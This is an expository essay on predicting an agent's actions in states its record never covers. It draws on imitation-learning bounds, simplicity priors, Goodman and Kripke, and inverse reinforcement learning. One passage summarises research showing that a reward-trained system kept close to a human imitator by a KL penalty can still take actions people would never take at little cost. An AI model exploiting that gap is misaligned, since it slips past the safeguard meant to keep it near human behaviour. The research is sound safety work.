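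By step t, the expert's expected reward depends on up to t junction choices, each with a weight of about 1/N. Some wrong guesses about the unseen choices make the estimated reward too high and others make it too low, so the errors partly cancel and leave an error of order √t/N. Adding this up over H steps gives H^(3/2)/N. If the errors all went in the same direction, they would be of order t/N at step t and add up to H²/N.

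This lower bound doesn't increase with the number of states, but another in Rajaraman and colleagues' 2020 paper does. That bound is of order |S|H/N and uses an environment in which each run stays in its starting state, so a map doesn't help if the log doesn't include that state. In our example, this second bound is 0.5, well below the 3.5 that MIMIC-MD guarantees.

If the learner also knows that the expert's policy is the best possible for the hidden rewards, the loss in the four-state example falls to order H/N, up to a logarithmic factor. This knowledge doesn't reduce the worst-case loss when the learner doesn't know the transitions.

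Few learners start with a complete model of how their environment responds to actions, but some can build one by trying actions out. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives lower bounds on how many expert runs and trials in the environment a learner needs. When expert runs are scarce, the number of trials needed grows with the number of candidate models and with the inverse square of the acceptable loss.

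### If the expert uses one rule throughout

The H² rate applies to experts who may follow a different rule at every step. With 100 states and 50 steps, such an expert's policy has 5,000 entries. If the expert uses one rule throughout, the policy has 100 entries, and a visit to a state at any step fills in that state's entry for every step.

We can use the missing-mass formula to bound the learner's expected loss from unseen states. Let q be the probability that a run includes a given state. All N recorded runs miss that state with probability (1 − q)^N, so the probability that a new run includes any unseen state is at most the sum of q(1 − q)^N over the states, which is at most |S|/(eN). The learner loses at most H in such a run, so its expected loss is at most |S|H/(eN). This bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

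Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a similar bound for any finite class of policies that includes a deterministic expert's. The learner picks the policy that makes the log most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most 8H ln(2|Π|/δ)/N, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. For lookup tables this is looser than the bound we just derived, but it doesn't require the observer to list the states.

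The proof counts whole runs that contain a disagreement between the learner and the expert. Such a run is equally likely whether the expert acts and we check what the learner would have done at each state, or the learner acts and we check the expert, because the two runs are alike up to the first disagreement. So letting the learner choose the actions does not make such runs more common.

| What the learner can assume | Loss with 10,000 runs | Runs needed for a loss of 1 |
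|---|---|---|
| Rule may change at each step, transitions unknown | 25 | 250,000 |
| Rule may change at each step, transitions known | 3.5 | 35,000 |
| One rule throughout, transitions unknown | 0.5 | 5,000 |

The table again uses 100 states and 50 steps, with a deterministic expert, and ignores constants.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They varied the length of the runs and scaled the rewards to keep the maximum total the same. As the runs got longer, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same for the robot and fell slightly for the game. They also proved that the remaining factor of H is unavoidable in general. Even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every learner can have a loss of order H/N, whether or not it can query the expert.

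### Experts who randomise

For experts who choose at random, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the expected loss of a learner that copies the recorded frequencies is of order |S|H²/N, up to a factor of log N. Foster and colleagues find that the loss can shrink much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. These results are compatible because the first is an average over all possible logs, while the second is about the loss that can result from a single log.

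Suppose an expert has one state and two actions, and takes each action with probability 1/2. Action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. In a log of 100 choices, the share of a's will typically be off by about 0.05, so the learner's average reward per choice will be about 0.05 above or below the expert's. These errors would average out over many logs, but the observer has only one.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that the slow rate is unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal. An optimal expert would randomise only between equally good actions, so it wouldn't matter if the learner got the frequencies slightly wrong.

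Noise in the expert's feedback also slows learning. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs a case with deterministic transitions and only two candidate policies, in which the learner knows the noise distribution. Even if the learner can interact with the expert, it still needs a number of runs proportional to H/ε² to reduce the error to ε, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

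Most of these results also assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A small neural network trained to imitate a larger one may not be able to, but it might still be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected total future reward from each action. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that being able to represent the value function is not enough for a learner that has only a log. Without further assumptions, the amount of data it needs grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's possible policies.

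### When the environment changes

Every bound so far assumes that future runs come from the same environment as the log. In the formula p(1 − p)^N, p is the probability that a state comes up later, and (1 − p)^N is the probability that the log missed it. Because both factors use the same p, a state that is likely to come up later was also likely to appear in the log, which keeps the missing mass small.

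If the environment changes and the state's probability rises from p to q, its contribution becomes q(1 − p)^N. A state that could never occur before has p = 0, so it contributes q however long the log is. Room 6 is such a state if the builder swaps the two doors, after which the agent spends half its steps there. A log of a million steps from before the swap would give a Good–Turing estimate of practically zero but would not contain room 6.

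Unseen states are less of a problem when the change in environment is limited. If no state becomes more than C times as likely, the expected share of draws in the new environment that land in unseen states is at most C|S|/(eN). With 100 states, 10,000 draws and C = 10, that is 3.7%. To use this bound, the observer needs a reason to believe in a particular value of C, and that reason can't come from the old environment's log.

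In a game, a player's environment includes the other players, so it changes whenever one of them changes strategy. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) prove that when a learner copies several agents at once from recorded play, its error depends on how well the record covers the situations that would follow if one of the agents changed strategy. If two players have cooperated in every round of 10,000 recorded games, an observer can expect almost no unseen histories in the next game, provided both keep to their strategies. If one defects in the first round, every later history in that game will be new.

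## Predicting unseen actions from simplicity

The observer may need to predict what the agent will do if it enters room 5. The log alone doesn't determine the action, so the observer has to assume something about how the agent's choices in different rooms are related. A common assumption is that the agent follows a simple rule.

### If every policy is equally likely

Suppose the observer tries to avoid any such assumption by giving each of the 729 deterministic memoryless policies the same prior probability. The nine that fit the log then each have a posterior probability of 1/9. Three of them take a in room 5, so the probability of a there is 1/3, and the same is true of b and c.

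Rajaraman and colleagues prove that if the expert's policy is drawn at random from all deterministic policies, then, given the log, every policy consistent with it is equally likely. The result holds for any finite number of states and actions, and the policies may change at each time step. A companion lemma extends it to a learner that chooses its own actions and asks the expert what it would do in each state the learner visits.

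The proof that no learner can always avoid a large loss relies on these lemmas, because a learner that does badly on average over all experts must do badly with at least one.

If every policy has the same weight, regularity in the log doesn't affect the prediction for an unseen room. If the building had 600 rooms and the agent had taken action a in 599 of them, the probability of a in the last room would still be only one third. Equal weights amount to assuming that the agent chose its action in each room independently and uniformly at random.

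The observer could also treat the possibilities equally in another way, by giving equal weight to every set of totals, such as "a in three rooms, b in two and c in one", and then dividing that weight equally among the policies with those totals. After the same log, a would have a probability of 3/7 in room 5, and b and c would have 2/7 each, because the agent has chosen a in more rooms. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared the two schemes in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) and rejected equal weights on complete descriptions, which here are the policies, because they make it impossible to learn from experience.

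### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared methods that learn a rule from examples, counting only their mistakes on inputs that were not among the examples. He proved that, loosely speaking, for any two methods A and B, there are as many possible rules on which A makes fewer mistakes as rules on which B does.

Unless we assume something about which rules are likely, cross-validation is neither better nor worse on Wolpert's measure than its seemingly absurd opposite, anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation chooses between learning methods by hiding part of the data, training each method on the rest and keeping the one that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst.

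Wolpert leaves out the examples because, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains, a method's ability to reproduce them can make its results misleading. Any observer can copy the log for rooms 1 to 4. Whatever an observer predicts for rooms 5 and 6, one of the nine policies matches both predictions, four match only one and four match neither, so on average two thirds of the predictions are wrong. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result that, with k possible answers and equal weights, every method has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs.

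Wolpert's result is consistent with the bounds from missing mass, which limit how often unseen states come up and assume nothing about what the agent does in them. Wolpert shows that even if the observer considers only a small class of rules, and one of them fits a very long log almost perfectly, we can't conclude that the rule will probably do well on unseen inputs.

The result depends on how we score predictions. Wolpert's theorem assumes each prediction is scored as right or wrong, and Wolpert (1995) notes that some methods have an advantage under other scores, such as squared error. In the example of the country that can invest 2 billion, 1 billion or half a billion dollars, if all three are equally likely at the high level, predicting 1 billion gives an average squared error of 0.42, while predicting 2 billion gives 1.08. But this advantage comes from choosing a number near the middle,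 which the observer could have done without reading the log.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* objects to the equal weights. Under equal weights, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even if it has been blue for a thousand years. Using them amounts to assuming that we can learn nothing about what we haven't seen from what we have. The paper instead considers a prior that favours short descriptions.

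### Weighting rules by their length

Here are two rules that fit the six-room log.

| Rule | Room 5 | Room 6 | Length | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in odd rooms, b in room 2, otherwise c | a | c | 10 bits | 1/1,024 |
| c from room 4 upward, b in room 2, otherwise a | c | c | 12 bits | 1/4,096 |

We'll call them the odd-room rule and the upper-room rule. We measure description lengths in bits, using some binary code for writing rules down. A rule whose description takes L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, the probability of producing that description by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

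The odd-room rule therefore starts with four times the weight of the upper-room rule. Both rules give the log the same probability, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after the observer reads it. If these were the only two candidates, the observer would give an 80% probability to the agent taking action a in room 5.

Ray Solomonoff developed this idea in the 1960s, using computer programs as the descriptions. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe it, the method considers every probabilistic rule that a computer could carry out and weights each one by the length of its program. (For a finite-state machine, the number of memory states can serve as a cruder measure of simplicity.)

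Simple rules help little in a building with six rooms, because a plain list of the six actions takes only 9.51 bits and neither rule is shorter. If the code allowed only lists, every policy would have the same length and we would again weight them all equally. With 600 rooms, a list takes 951 bits, while the odd-room rule still takes about 10.

A short rule that fits only four rooms is also weak evidence of a pattern. At most 1,024 rules can have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, but there are only 81 ways to assign actions to four rooms, so one of those rules could easily fit by luck. For 20 rooms there are about 3.5 billion ways. If the agent had chosen each action uniformly at random, the probability that any of the 1,024 rules would fit all 20 rooms is less than one in three million. An observer who finds such a rule can be confident that the agent's choices in those rooms follow a pattern,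 but still has to decide which pattern to extend to the next room.

### Changing the language

The odd-room rule is shorter only if the code has a short word for "odd". Suppose rooms 4 to 6 are upstairs, and the observer's code has a short word for "upstairs" but none for "odd". The odd-room rule might then take 12 bits and the upper-room rule 10, which makes the odds 1 to 4 against the odd-room rule. With the same log and the same preference for short descriptions, the observer now predicts with 80% probability that the agent takes c in room 5.

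Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If this gives us reason to expect the next emeralds to be green, it seems to give us just as much reason to expect them to be grue, which would make them blue.

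We can do the same with the rooms. Let x mean "a in rooms 1 to 4 and c in rooms 5 and 6", and let y mean "c in rooms 1 to 4 and a in rooms 5 and 6". The rule "x in odd rooms, b in room 2, otherwise y" fits the log. It has the same form and length as the odd-room rule, but it predicts c in room 5.

Goodman argued that whether a word seems artificial depends on which words we start with. x seems artificial to us because its definition mentions particular rooms. But someone who grew up with x and y would define a as "x in rooms 1 to 4 and y in rooms 5 and 6", and would find our word just as artificial.

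Goodman proposed that we should prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, such as "green", over words with no such record, such as "grue". An observer of logs could likewise prefer descriptions that have worked for other agents. This is sensible when the new agent resembles the old ones, but that resemblance is an assumption.

### The invariance theorem

Mathematicians have a partial answer to the problem of choosing a language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This depends on the programming language, which is why Cohen and colleagues define it "given a fixed compiler". The invariance theorem limits how much it depends on the language. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

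K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

To prove this, we write an interpreter in U that can run any program written in V, and let c be its length. To produce x in U, we put this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x. The same interpreter works for every x, so c doesn't depend on x.

Weighting rules by simplicity gives a useful guarantee if the observer will make many predictions and learn the right answer after each one. Suppose the true rule is deterministic, its description takes L bits, and the observer always predicts the action with the most weight. With three actions, that action has at least a third of the remaining weight, so each mistake removes at least that much. The true rule's weight stays at 2^−L, so the observer can make at most L/log₂ 1.5 mistakes, or about 1.7 per bit.

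For a rule of 10 bits, the observer makes at most 17 mistakes. A language that needs a further 100 bits to describe the same rule raises the limit to 188. If the agent has a million rooms, both limits are small by comparison.

With six rooms, both limits are useless, because there are only six actions to predict. The theorem also allows the order in which we prefer the rules to change completely. We reversed the odds between the odd-room and upper-room rules by changing each length by only two bits, whereas a translator between two real programming languages usually takes thousands. The six-room log supplied 6.34 bits, which is too few to correct a bad choice of language, and no log can correct it for states that the agent never visits.

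An observer who knows how the agent works has a better basis for choosing among the rules that fit the log. For example, if the agent's programming language has a command for odd numbers, rules about odd numbers are more plausible.

### Plus and quus

Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked whether any fact determines which rule a person has been following.

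If you have never added numbers as large as 57, all your past answers fit both addition and "quus", a function Kripke defines as the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and 5 otherwise. When someone asks you for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have always meant quus by "plus", so the answer consistent with your past use is 5. What fact about you makes the sceptic wrong?

Your earlier sums are a log, and plus and quus are two policies that fit it. Kripke rejects the reply that we should choose plus because it is the simpler function. Simplicity can only help us choose between two hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function you meant.

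A more promising reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. Kripke has two main objections. First, our dispositions are finite, while addition is defined for all numbers, including some so long that we would die before we finished reading them. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry still means plus and gets some of her sums wrong, but if her dispositions determined which function she meant, none of her answers could be wrong.

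Defenders of the reply can appeal to how she would answer under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no slips. But nobody knows what a person with an enormously enlarged brain would say. Stipulating that she would give the correct sums assumes that she meant plus, which is what the sceptic questions. Kripke adds that a disposition determines only how she *will* answer, not how she *should* answer given what she means.

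The dispositional reply works better for a policy. The observer usually wants to know what the agent will do, so if the agent regularly forgets to carry, that is part of its policy. Kripke's objection about mistakes applies only if the observer wants to describe what the agent is trying to compute. The earlier robot intended a but carried out b because of a motor fault. We could say that it follows its table and sometimes fails, or that it follows a policy that includes the failures. Kripke similarly argues that we can't tell from any machine's behaviour which function it computes until we have decided what counts as a breakdown.

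The objection about finiteness carries over in part. An agent may have no disposition for an input too large for it to process, so its policy has no entry there. Where a disposition does exist, the observer still has to find out what it is. The agent may be disposed to take a in room 5, but its choices in rooms 1 to 4 are equally compatible with a disposition to take c.

### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

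An observer who uses a simplicity prior should therefore keep some doubt about unvisited states. Cohen and colleagues quantify this doubt and explain why a longer log does little to reduce it. They consider an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a demonstrator's actions, and ask what it will predict after an event that has never happened before.

1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator.
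2. Add a clause that makes it behave in some other way once the event has happened.
3. If the clause takes Δ bits, the new program has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of the original.
4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so nothing the imitator observes can change the ratio between their weights.

We can do this to every program the imitator considers, so when the event happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the total weight supports the other behaviour.

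Suppose the clause "in room 5, take c" is 8 bits long. The imitator must then give c a probability of at least 1/256 when the agent first enters room 5, even after a million steps in rooms 1 to 4. Even if the demonstrator would never take c there, the imitator has too little information to rule it out, so giving c a probability of zero would be wrong. Moore's theorem used a similar construction, a machine that changes its behaviour as soon as the experiment ends. The simplicity prior penalises each such change by the length of the clause that describes it, so short clauses get only a small penalty.

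A longer log helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred. Once the agent has visited room 5, an unprecedented event must be something else, which may take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

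Developers of language models often train a system to earn rewards while penalising it for departing from a model that imitates people. The penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large if the system often takes actions to which the imitator gives very low probability. But the system can keep the penalty small and still do things that those people would never do. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of 1/256, taking it incurs a penalty of only 8 bits.

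The theorem describes an ideal imitator that no computer could run. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model under such a penalty and found evidence that the argument is plausibly relevant in practice, though the model's behaviour was not catastrophic. They suggest a safer imitator that asks for help when uncertain, instead of averaging over all the policies it can't exclude.

### Learning what to expect from other policies

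An observer with logs from many agents can use them to decide which patterns to expect in a new agent. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) tests such a method, including on held-out states.

Their method, Behavioral INR, uses one neural network for all the policies. The network takes a state and produces an action, and a code of 64 numbers adjusts the network to a particular episode. Training fits the network and the codes to the recorded actions, without labels for which policy produced which episode. For a new episode, the researchers keep the network fixed and search for the code that best reproduces the episode's actions. With that code, the network gives an action for every state, including states the episode doesn't contain.

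A code can fit the new episode only by using patterns that the network learned from other episodes. The network therefore functions as the description language. The search also slightly penalises codes with large numbers, which resembles a weak prior.

One test used Seek-Avoid, a simulated arena in which the agent collects some objects and avoids others. Kang and Narasimhan compared their method with three others that compute a code directly from the recent history. They tested each method first on the range of states used in training, then on the same policies in a different range. The table gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly.

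| Method | Same range of states | Held-out states |
|---|---|---|
| History transformer | 64.4% | 31.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 59.0% | 29.5% |
| Behavioral INR | 57.7% | 27.7% |
| Diffusion model | 26.0% | 17.2% |

The accuracy of the three better methods fell by about half. But a simple classifier trained on labelled codes from Behavioral INR still identified the acting policy every time in both conditions. Recognising a policy is evidently much easier than predicting what it does in unfamiliar states.

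The same gap appeared with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in a test with held-out states and the largest of three datasets. The classifier identified the policy every time from Behavioral INR's codes and 76% of the time from the variational autoencoder's. But the autoencoder predicted the actions better, with a median squared error of 0.31 against 0.40. These are averages over only two training runs, and Behavioral INR's error varied a lot between them.

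For human behaviour, the study tested whether a classifier could recognise individuals, not whether it could predict their actions. On held-out racing data from 21 Formula One drivers, the classifier picked the right driver 19% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

The policies in these tests share several features that make prediction easier. Each stays the same throughout an episode, and the method treats each as a deterministic function of the state. The network was also trained on the held-out policies, though in other states. In the simulations, the policies came from common sources. The Hopper policies were saved versions of trained controllers. The researchers generated another set of artificial policies from Gaussian random fields, a standard way to produce random functions that usually give similar outputs for similar inputs.

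An agent whose behaviour changes abruptly in unfamiliar states would be a much harder test. Suppose room 5 triggers a safety routine, and none of the training policies has one. The observer could not foresee the routine from a code fitted to the agent's choices in rooms 1 to 4.

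## Predicting unseen actions from assumed goals and beliefs

If the agent in the six rooms has a goal, that goal connects its choices in different rooms. An observer who knew the goal could work out what the agent would do in room 5, much as we expect a commuter who finds her station closed to look for a bus.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each state or to each action in a state, and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. An observer can then use the inferred reward function to predict unseen actions.

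1. Find the reward functions under which every logged action is a best action.
2. For each of these reward functions, calculate the best action in the unvisited state.
3. If they all give the same action, predict it.

On our map this can't help with room 5. Every action there leads to room 1, so an agent that cares only about which rooms it visits has no reason to prefer one action over another. We therefore change the map so that in room 5, action a leads to room 1, b to room 3 and c to room 4. The log contains no visit to room 5, so it fits both maps equally well.

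The agent might have any of six simple goals. Under each, it wants to spend as many steps as possible in one particular room and cares slightly more about earlier steps than later ones.

| Favourite room | Does the goal fit the log? | Best action in room 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, the agent could have stayed there with c | |
| 2 | No, the agent could have stayed there with a or c | |
| 3 | Yes | b |
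| 4 | Yes | c |
| 5 | Yes | c |
| 6 | No, the agent could have gone there from room 1 with b | |

The log rules out three of the six goals. The other three all explain why the agent chose c in room 4, because c is the only action that can lead to room 5, and room 5 now has a short cut to rooms 3 and 4. But they imply different actions in room 5.

### Why so many goals fit

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the complete set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, a problem they call degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because no action is better than any other. It fits every possible log and predicts nothing about room 5.

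If we allow any reward function, assuming that the agent maximises reward excludes none of the nine deterministic memoryless policies that fit the six-room log. For any of them, we can define a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, which makes that policy the only optimal one. We could narrow down the policies in the table only because we considered just six goals.

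To choose among the reward functions, Ng and Russell suggest picking one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse policies. They also add a penalty. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty encourages the reward to be non-zero in only a few states. One of their three algorithms needs only a finite set of trajectories.

We apply a simple version of the first suggestion to the three goals that fit. Suppose each step in the favourite room is worth 1, and each further step of delay reduces that value by 10%. For each room in the log, we calculate how much the agent would lose by taking the second-best action once, then add up the losses. The total is 0.393 if the favourite room is 4, 0.387 if it is 3 and 0.125 if it is 5. The heuristic selects the goal with the largest total, room 4, and predicts action c in room 5. If we had made a step in room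 3 worth 1.02 instead of 1, it would have selected room 3 and predicted b, so the log gives us little reason to believe the prediction.

### Restricting the goals or adding noise

Another approach is to decide in advance what the agent might care about. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method is meant for tasks like driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade off competing aims. If the features are speed and distance from the car ahead, the observer can estimate their weights from recorded journeys and use them to predict how the driver will behave on an unrecorded road. But the prediction will be wrong if the driver also avoids some roads for a reason that isn't among the features.

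A third approach assumes that the agent can make mistakes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes what was then the most popular version. It treats the agent as noisily rational, so better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible. Zero reward no longer fits every log as well as other rewards do, because an agent with nothing to gain would choose at random. It would make the six logged choices with probability (1/3)^6, or 1/729, while an agent with a suitable reward would be much more likely to make them.

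However, a lot of ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the reward functions that lead to a given policy of this noisy kind. In the usual form of the model, they are

R(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. We can choose the number V(s) for each state freely. In the six rooms this gives us six free numbers, and whatever we choose, the agent's behaviour stays exactly the same.

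The different reward functions can predict different behaviour once the transitions change, for example if a builder swaps two doors. Cao and colleagues show that observers can resolve the ambiguity if they see the agent pursue the same reward with two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, but a log from one building provides neither.

### Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

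These methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

They give the observer the agent's complete policy, which is far more than a log. They then split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. A pair is compatible if its planner produces the agent's policy when given its reward function. For the six rooms, all these pairs are compatible with a policy that seeks out room 4.

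| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To be in room 4 as often as possible | As well as possible |
| To avoid room 4 as much as possible | As badly as possible |
| Nothing, since all outcomes are equally good | It follows its action table regardless |
| To do what its action table prescribes | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything but what its table prescribes | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

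Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because the planner can ignore the reward and follow the table. Someone who wants to help the agent therefore can't tell from its behaviour alone whether to make room 4 easier to reach or lock the door. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy a helper follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest loss any policy could suffer. Studying the agent's behaviour can't reduce this worst case, because every reward function fits that behaviour.

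In the published version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong add that watching the agent in more environments need not help either. An agent that plans perfectly for a goal will behave identically in every environment to one that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for it.

They argue that a preference for short descriptions doesn't favour the intended pair. Every compatible pair has to generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last three pairs in the table come close to this minimum, because each needs only that program and a few extra lines. The pair with the opposite goal needs two more minus signs than the intended pair.

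They also argue that the intended pair for a human would be much longer than the minimum, because it contains information about every mistake the person makes. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after seeing irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people and cultures disagree about. The published paper offers this part of the argument as a conjecture.

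### Could the intended explanation be the simplest?

One can object that the intended pair may itself be the shortest program for the policy. We can call this the Occam sufficiency hypothesis. If people act as they do because they have certain goals and plan imperfectly, the shortest way to describe their behaviour may be to describe those goals and that planning. The degenerate pairs would contain this description, so they would be slightly longer.

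Evidence that human goals and biases are complicated doesn't refute the hypothesis. Human behaviour is complicated, so we should expect even its shortest description to be long. A version of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to physics. We could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

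The 2018 paper proves that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, but the proof assumes that describing the policy together with the agent's mistakes takes more than 5C bits beyond the policy alone, where C is a small constant for simple operations. The hypothesis contradicts this assumption, because if the intended pair were the shortest program for the policy, we could calculate the mistakes from it with about C extra bits. So the theorem can't settle the disagreement.

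I doubt that the hypothesis is true of people, because a brain has many interacting parts, and its shortest description may not divide neatly into one goal and one planner. Even if it were true, the preference for the intended goal over its opposite would depend on how much two minus signs add to the description's length, which is a matter of convention. Engineers often write planners that minimise a loss function, and such a program, read literally as a planner and a reward function, is an agent that minimises its reward.

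Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for interpretation, because their answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine someone at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, curses, blushes and looks at the floor. We conclude that she wanted to spell the word correctly, but only because we assume that embarrassment is a sign of failure. They call this a normative assumption. Once we have made a few such assumptions, simplicity becomes useful again. For example, it is simpler to suppose that embarrassment means much the same thing each time.

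Researchers can also limit the planners they consider. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who inferred the preferences of simulated agents choosing between vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Evans and his colleagues considered six planners, including one that sets off for a café without foreseeing that a nearby doughnut shop will tempt it. They inferred the preferences fairly well, but they did not include a planner that tries to fail. Even with only these six planners, some results had the form "either the agent is very noisy or it doesn't foresee its own temptations".

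The ambiguity matters less for predicting an agent's behaviour than for helping it. All compatible pairs produce the same policy, so an observer who picks the one with the opposite goal will still predict every action correctly. But a log shows only part of the policy. A pair that just restates the action table can't fill in the rest, though a goal might. In a large building, for example, "take the shortest route to room 500" is a short rule of the kind a simplicity prior favours. We can use it to predict the agent's actions without deciding whether the agent wants to reach room 500 or is trying to avoid it and failing.

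### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even if the observer knows what the agent wants, the agent's actions in a new situation still depend on what it believes about that situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far behaviour can reveal those beliefs. Their main results rest on three assumptions.

- The agent chooses the decision that it expects to give the highest utility, and the observer can see the utility that results.
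- The agent's world model correctly predicts what each decision leads to in the environment where the observer has watched it.
- The observer has seen the results of every possible decision, including those that the agent now rejects.

In the paper, a world model is a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. We can use them to ask what would happen if someone fixed one of the variables from outside. The paper claims only that the agent behaves as if it contained these equations, not that it literally does.

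This observer has much more information than a log of states and actions provides. The third assumption also excludes an agent that has always made the same choice. If a medical system had only given one treatment, it might believe that another works equally well for present patients and better for future ones, and no record of its choices could rule out that belief.

### Two world models that fit the same patients

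In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to get as many successes as possible. The data also record each patient's blood pressure as either 0 or 1. Patients are of five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is.

| Type | Blood pressure | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | failure | success |
| 2 | 0 | failure | success |
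| 3 | 0 | success | failure |
| 4 | 1 | success | success |
| 5 | 0 | failure | failure |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the system prefers treatment 1. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Which treatment will the system choose?

Types 1 and 4 have a blood pressure of 1 anyway, so the second drug changes nothing for them. For types 2, 3 and 5, the data don't show what would happen at a blood pressure of 1, so the system could hold different beliefs about it. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both fit the data perfectly.

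| Type | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | success | failure | success |
| 2 | failure | failure | success | failure |
| 3 | failure | success | success | failure |
| 4 | success | success | success | success |
| 5 | failure | success | success | failure |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

A system with model A will choose treatment 1, and a system with model B will choose treatment 0. The two systems behave identically until doctors introduce the second drug.

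Forcing a patient's blood pressure to 1 may not make them respond like patients whose blood pressure is already 1, because the two may differ in hidden ways, such as their fitness or attitude to health. So we can't predict how that patient would respond just from the fact that treatment 1 works for all the patients already at 1 and treatment 0 works for half of them.

### How common must the new situation have been?

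Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition under which the observer can rule out a decision. The general formula allows for a context, meaning information the agent sees before it decides. Without a context, the formula's denominators equal 1 and it becomes much simpler.

Let q be the share of patients who have a blood pressure of 1 without the second drug. Among them, let s₁ be the success rate of treatment 1 and s₀ that of treatment 0. The remaining share, 1 − q, is where the system's beliefs are unconstrained. In the worst case for treatment 1, the system believes that under the second drug treatment 1 would fail for all of these patients and treatment 0 would work for all of them. The expected advantage of treatment 1 is then

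s₁q − (s₀q + 1 − q)

In the example, q is 0.4, s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0.5. This gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, which is the value model B implies. Treatment 0's worst-case advantage over treatment 1 is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the one the system prefers.

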